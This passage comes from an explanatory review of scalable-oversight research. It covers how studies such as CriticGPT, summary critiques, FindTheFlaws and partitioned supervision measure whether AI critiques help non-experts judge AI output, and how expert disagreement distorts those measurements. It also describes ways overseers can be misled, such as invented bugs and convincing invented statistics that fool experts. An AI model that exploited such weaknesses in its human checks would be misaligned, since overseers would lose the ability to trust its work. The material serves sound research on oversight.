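In the second study, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and checked them online, and one group also got the model's advice on what to check. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. An assisted non-expert's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for a reference standard, even after they have tried to check the work.

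### Critiques of summaries

Summaries have no answer key, so an experiment on them needs other evidence that assistance improves people's judgment. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that OpenAI trained to criticise summaries. Paid labellers read a summary of one aspect of a text and listed every problem they could find. Some also saw up to eight criticisms from the model.

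Labellers working alone found a problem in 54% of model-written summaries, and those with help found one in 78%. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with help. The help changed their verdicts but didn't necessarily improve them. Saunders and colleagues point out that a misleading criticism of a good summary can look the same as a sound criticism of a bad one. Labellers agreed about 75% of the time when comparing two summaries and no more often when comparing two criticisms, so the criticisms were no easier to judge.

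To get firmer evidence, the researchers had some labellers write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Other labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, a difference of 18 points (95% interval about 4 to 32). The writers of the flawed summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid, and they accepted 71% of those written with help and 73% of those written without. This suggests the extra criticisms were about as sound as the others, though only one person judged the criticisms of each summary.

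This is good evidence that the model helped people notice flaws. It doesn't show that they reached an expert's level, because the study included no experts and the task was not especially hard, taking labellers about ten minutes at most.

### Critiques of code

Two years later OpenAI tried the same approach on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out mistakes in programs. Contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each one. Contractors from the same pool then either reviewed the code, which took about 50 minutes per program, or rated reviews without knowing who had written them.

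CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did alone. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred reviews by contractors assisted by CriticGPT to reviews by unassisted contractors in 60% of comparisons. The assisted reviews were also more comprehensive than the unassisted ones, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mainly helped by removing some of CriticGPT's invented bugs and trivial complaints.

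Raters agreed more often on whether a review mentioned the inserted bug than on the review's other qualities, such as comprehensiveness. They often disagreed about which of two reviews was better overall, especially for ordinary model-written code without a described bug. An inserted bug gave them something definite to look for, much as the reference answers did for raters in the study by Fan and colleagues.

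But inserted bugs differ from the ones models make by themselves. McAleese and colleagues found that one version of CriticGPT, trained mainly on inserted bugs, learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. A test that used only inserted bugs would not have revealed this weakness.

The benefit also largely disappeared in an experiment that used software tests as the standard. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to their accuracy. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic could not spot the bugs in solutions to problems this hard. The later, more thorough version might have done better, but the result suggests that people can write better-liked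 reviews with AI help and still be no better at telling working code from broken code.

### How much of a real gain is visible

When experts supply the reference standard, their own mistakes hide part of any improvement. As in the comparisons of AI judges with experts, a difference in accuracy shrinks by a factor of 2p − 1 when researchers measure it as agreement with an expert who is right with probability p and makes independent errors. If two experts agree with each other at a rate of A, then 2p − 1 equals √(2A − 1), so

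measured gain = real gain × √(2A − 1)

The table shows what happens if help raises non-experts' accuracy from 60% to 80%, roughly the gain on MMLU. The last column gives the number of pairs each group must judge for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, if every judgment is about a different pair.

| Agreement between two experts | Score without help | Score with help | Measured gain | Pairs per group |
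|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key instead of experts | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 80 |
| 90% | 59% | 77% | 18 points | 105 |
| 71% | 56% | 69% | 13 points | 215 |
| 60% | 54% | 63% | 9 points | 470 |

When experts agree 60% of the time, the experiment has to be about six times as large as it would be with an answer key. Using a panel of experts reduces the problem. At 71% agreement, the majority of three experts is right 92% of the time, and the same improvement is measured as 17 points, instead of 13 with a single expert.

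These figures assume that all pairs are equally hard, but help probably matters most on hard ones. In the earlier example, 42% of pairs are obvious and experts guess on the rest. Non-experts who do the same are right 71% of the time. If help raises their accuracy on the hard pairs from 50% to 75%, their overall accuracy rises to about 86%, but their agreement with an expert or a panel stays at 71%.

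Saunders and colleagues may have run into this problem in an abandoned experiment. They used the verdicts of five unaided people as the reference and tested whether critiques made one person more accurate at comparing summaries. Critiques written by people improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, so the method could detect some gains. The improvement from the model's critiques was small and could have been noise. Either those critiques did little good, or they helped mostly on pairs of summaries where the five people were guessing.

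### Helping, matching and surpassing

The claim that assistance helps is the easiest to support. If non-experts' errors are independent of experts' errors, assistance can raise expected agreement with experts only by making non-experts more accurate, and the gain in accuracy is larger than the measured gain in agreement. But an assistant that makes the same mistakes as experts can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. In the earlier example, an invented statistic fools every expert on a tenth of the pairs. If unassisted non-experts choose at random on those pairs and assisted ones always trust the statistic, assistance raises agreement with experts by 5 percentage points across the whole set and lowers accuracy by the same amount.

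Showing that assisted non-experts match an expert takes much more evidence. Researchers have to score another expert against the same reference and decide in advance how large a shortfall they would accept, as in the tests for AI judges. When experts agree 71% of the time, a 5-point shortfall in accuracy lowers agreement by only 3.2 points. Even if assisted non-experts were exactly as accurate as experts, each group would have to judge about 3,100 different pairs to have an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of that size. With an answer key, each group would need about 900. For comparison, GDPval has 220 tasks with expert grades.

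Agreement with experts can't show that assisted non-experts surpass them, however large the experiment. Suppose that in 20% of the pairs of reports, the worse report contains a convincing invented statistic, which each expert independently has an 80% chance of being misled by. On the other pairs, each expert is right 85% of the time and an assisted non-expert 88%.

| | Real accuracy | Agreement with one expert |
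|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 72% | 73% |
| Non-expert whose assistant always trusts the statistic | 70% | 77% |
| Non-expert whose assistant always checks the statistic | 90% | 65% |

The second person scores above the expert-level mark but is slightly less accurate than an expert. The third is far more accurate than any expert but gets the lowest score. As with AI judges, researchers need evidence from outside the experts' original votes to tell these people apart.

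### Planted and expert-checked flaws

Researchers can test whether assisted non-experts surpass experts by planting flaws in the work, because whoever plants a flaw knows at least one thing that is wrong with it. If the non-experts find planted flaws more often than the experts do, they have surpassed the experts at that task, even if the experts can't agree on the quality of the work as a whole.

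*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to subjects that need expertise. Its five datasets contain long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with notes on the errors in the flawed ones. For the science questions, 20 experts, 17 with a relevant PhD, checked deceptive solutions drafted by a model. The experts rewrote most of these so that a non-expert could plausibly believe them even with internet access.

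An experiment of this kind also needs to include sound work, because a reviewer who rejects every report will catch every flaw. A reviewer who lists 50 possible problems will catch more flaws than one who lists the three serious ones. The programming dataset deals with reviewers who reject everything by pairing half of its 648 problems with correct solutions.

Flaws that nobody planted are harder to establish. In one of the datasets, specialists marked each sentence in model-written arguments that seemed false, illogical or misleading. Two doctors reviewed 2,383 sentences on surgery. Both faulted 598, neither faulted 1,306, and only one faulted the remaining 479, which the dataset labels "ambiguous". The doctors therefore agreed on 80% of the sentences, which gives a kappa of about 0.56 if each faulted the same number. This is better agreement than in most studies of whole reports, but 44%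 of the sentences that either doctor faulted were faulted by only one.

AI output can also influence the experts who check it. Clinicians could see GPT-4's answers to the medical questions while they gave their own and assessed the model's. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-4 was wrong on 80% of them according to the answer key. On the first 149 questions, one clinician agreed with GPT-4 69% of the time and with the key 46% of the time. Before the other 170, the clinicians learned that GPT-4 did badly on this set, and this clinician then agreed with GPT-4 58% of the time and with the key equally often. The later questions may have differed from the earlier ones, and the other clinicians as a group showed no such change. Still, this result is one more reason to record experts' answers before they see the model's.

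### Testing only where experts agree

Keeping only the items on which all experts agree also gives a cleaner reference. If two experts agree 71% of the time and all items are equally hard, three experts will be unanimous on 57% of the items and right on 99% of those. A real gain of 20 points will show up almost in full when measured on the unanimous items.

But in the example where 42% of pairs are obvious and experts guess on the rest, three experts will also be unanimous on 57% of the pairs. About three-quarters of those are obvious pairs, which non-experts can judge without help. The experts agree on the others only by luck, so help that works on hard pairs still produces no measured gain.

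Selection can also inflate the experts' own scores. *FindTheFlaws* sets aside 97 of its 319 medical questions because neither of the two clinicians who answered each one chose the answer in the key. The exclusion is reasonable, since the key may be wrong, or British and American practice may differ. But it raises one clinician's rate of agreement with the key from 52% to 75%, because it removes only questions on which that clinician disagreed with the key. Comparing assisted non-experts with the 75% figure would make them look worse than they should.

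Researchers can avoid this by using one group of experts to select the items and another to set the expert-level mark. They should also report results for the items they dropped, even if those scores are hard to interpret.

### Verdicts that change after new evidence

Staged unblinding could also test whether non-experts noticed something that experts missed. After judging a report alone, an expert would see what an assisted non-expert found, such as a statistic that doesn't appear in the cited source. If the expert checks the source and changes the verdict, that is evidence the non-expert was right when the two first disagreed.

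McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

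The 24% and 6% figures are hard to compare, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged and the second seems to cover all of them. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, including all of the 6% that a second rater would have marked down anyway, then 24% of the flagged answers would get low ratings even if the critiques changed nobody's mind. The contractors also seem to have been reviewing other people's verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how often people change their own.

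A fair test would need two control groups, because experts also change their verdicts for reasons other than new evidence. The surgeons discussed earlier reversed about 23% of their answers when they saw the same cases again. One control group would take a second look with no new evidence, and the other would see false objections that sound as convincing as the true ones. If experts changed 10% of their verdicts with no new evidence, 25% after a false objection and 40% after a true one, persuasive writing alone would account for 15 of the 30 points that seemed to come from the evidence.

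An expert can accept that an objection is true without changing their verdict, so experts should record separately whether each objection is true and whether it matters.

### Specialists who only rule answers out

For some problems, no single expert knows the right answer, but specialists can rule out wrong ones. A cardiologist, for example, may be unable to diagnose a patient but confident that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such rejections.

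For each multiple-choice question, the researcher picks one option at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist rejects it, the researcher checks whether the model chose it. A model that is right never chooses a correctly rejected option. With four options, a model that is wrong chooses it a third of the time, because any of the three wrong options is equally likely to be the one rejected. With K options, this gives

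accuracy = (K − 1) × share of rejected options that the model avoided − (K − 2)

If a model avoids the rejected option on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The same calculation works for people, so researchers could use it to compare non-experts with and without help.

A rejection contains less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. To match the precision of n full answers, it takes

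n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy)

rejections. At 70% accuracy with four options, about 390 rejections are as useful as 100 full answers. At 20% accuracy with 16 options, it takes 7,100. One of the tests by Yin and colleagues was of this kind, with financial reports from 16 industries. On the smaller version of that dataset, the estimate from rejections was 11%, with a typical standard deviation of 16 points, while full answers gave 19%.

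The method also magnifies specialists' mistakes. In the four-option example, if 5% of the rejections rule out the right answer, the model will avoid the rejected option only 87% of the time, and its estimated accuracy will fall from 70% to 61%. Yin and colleagues generated their rejections from answer keys, so their experiments don't show how often real specialists would make such mistakes.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that rejections may be hard to define for open-ended work. They suggest turning some problems into multiple-choice ones, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether a bug comes from their part. That works because the product has a fixed list of parts, but a request to assess Japan's elderly consumer market has no fixed list of possible answers. A demographer could reject a report's population figures and an accountant could reject its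 cost estimates, but a report that neither rejects might still be of little use to the person who asked for it.
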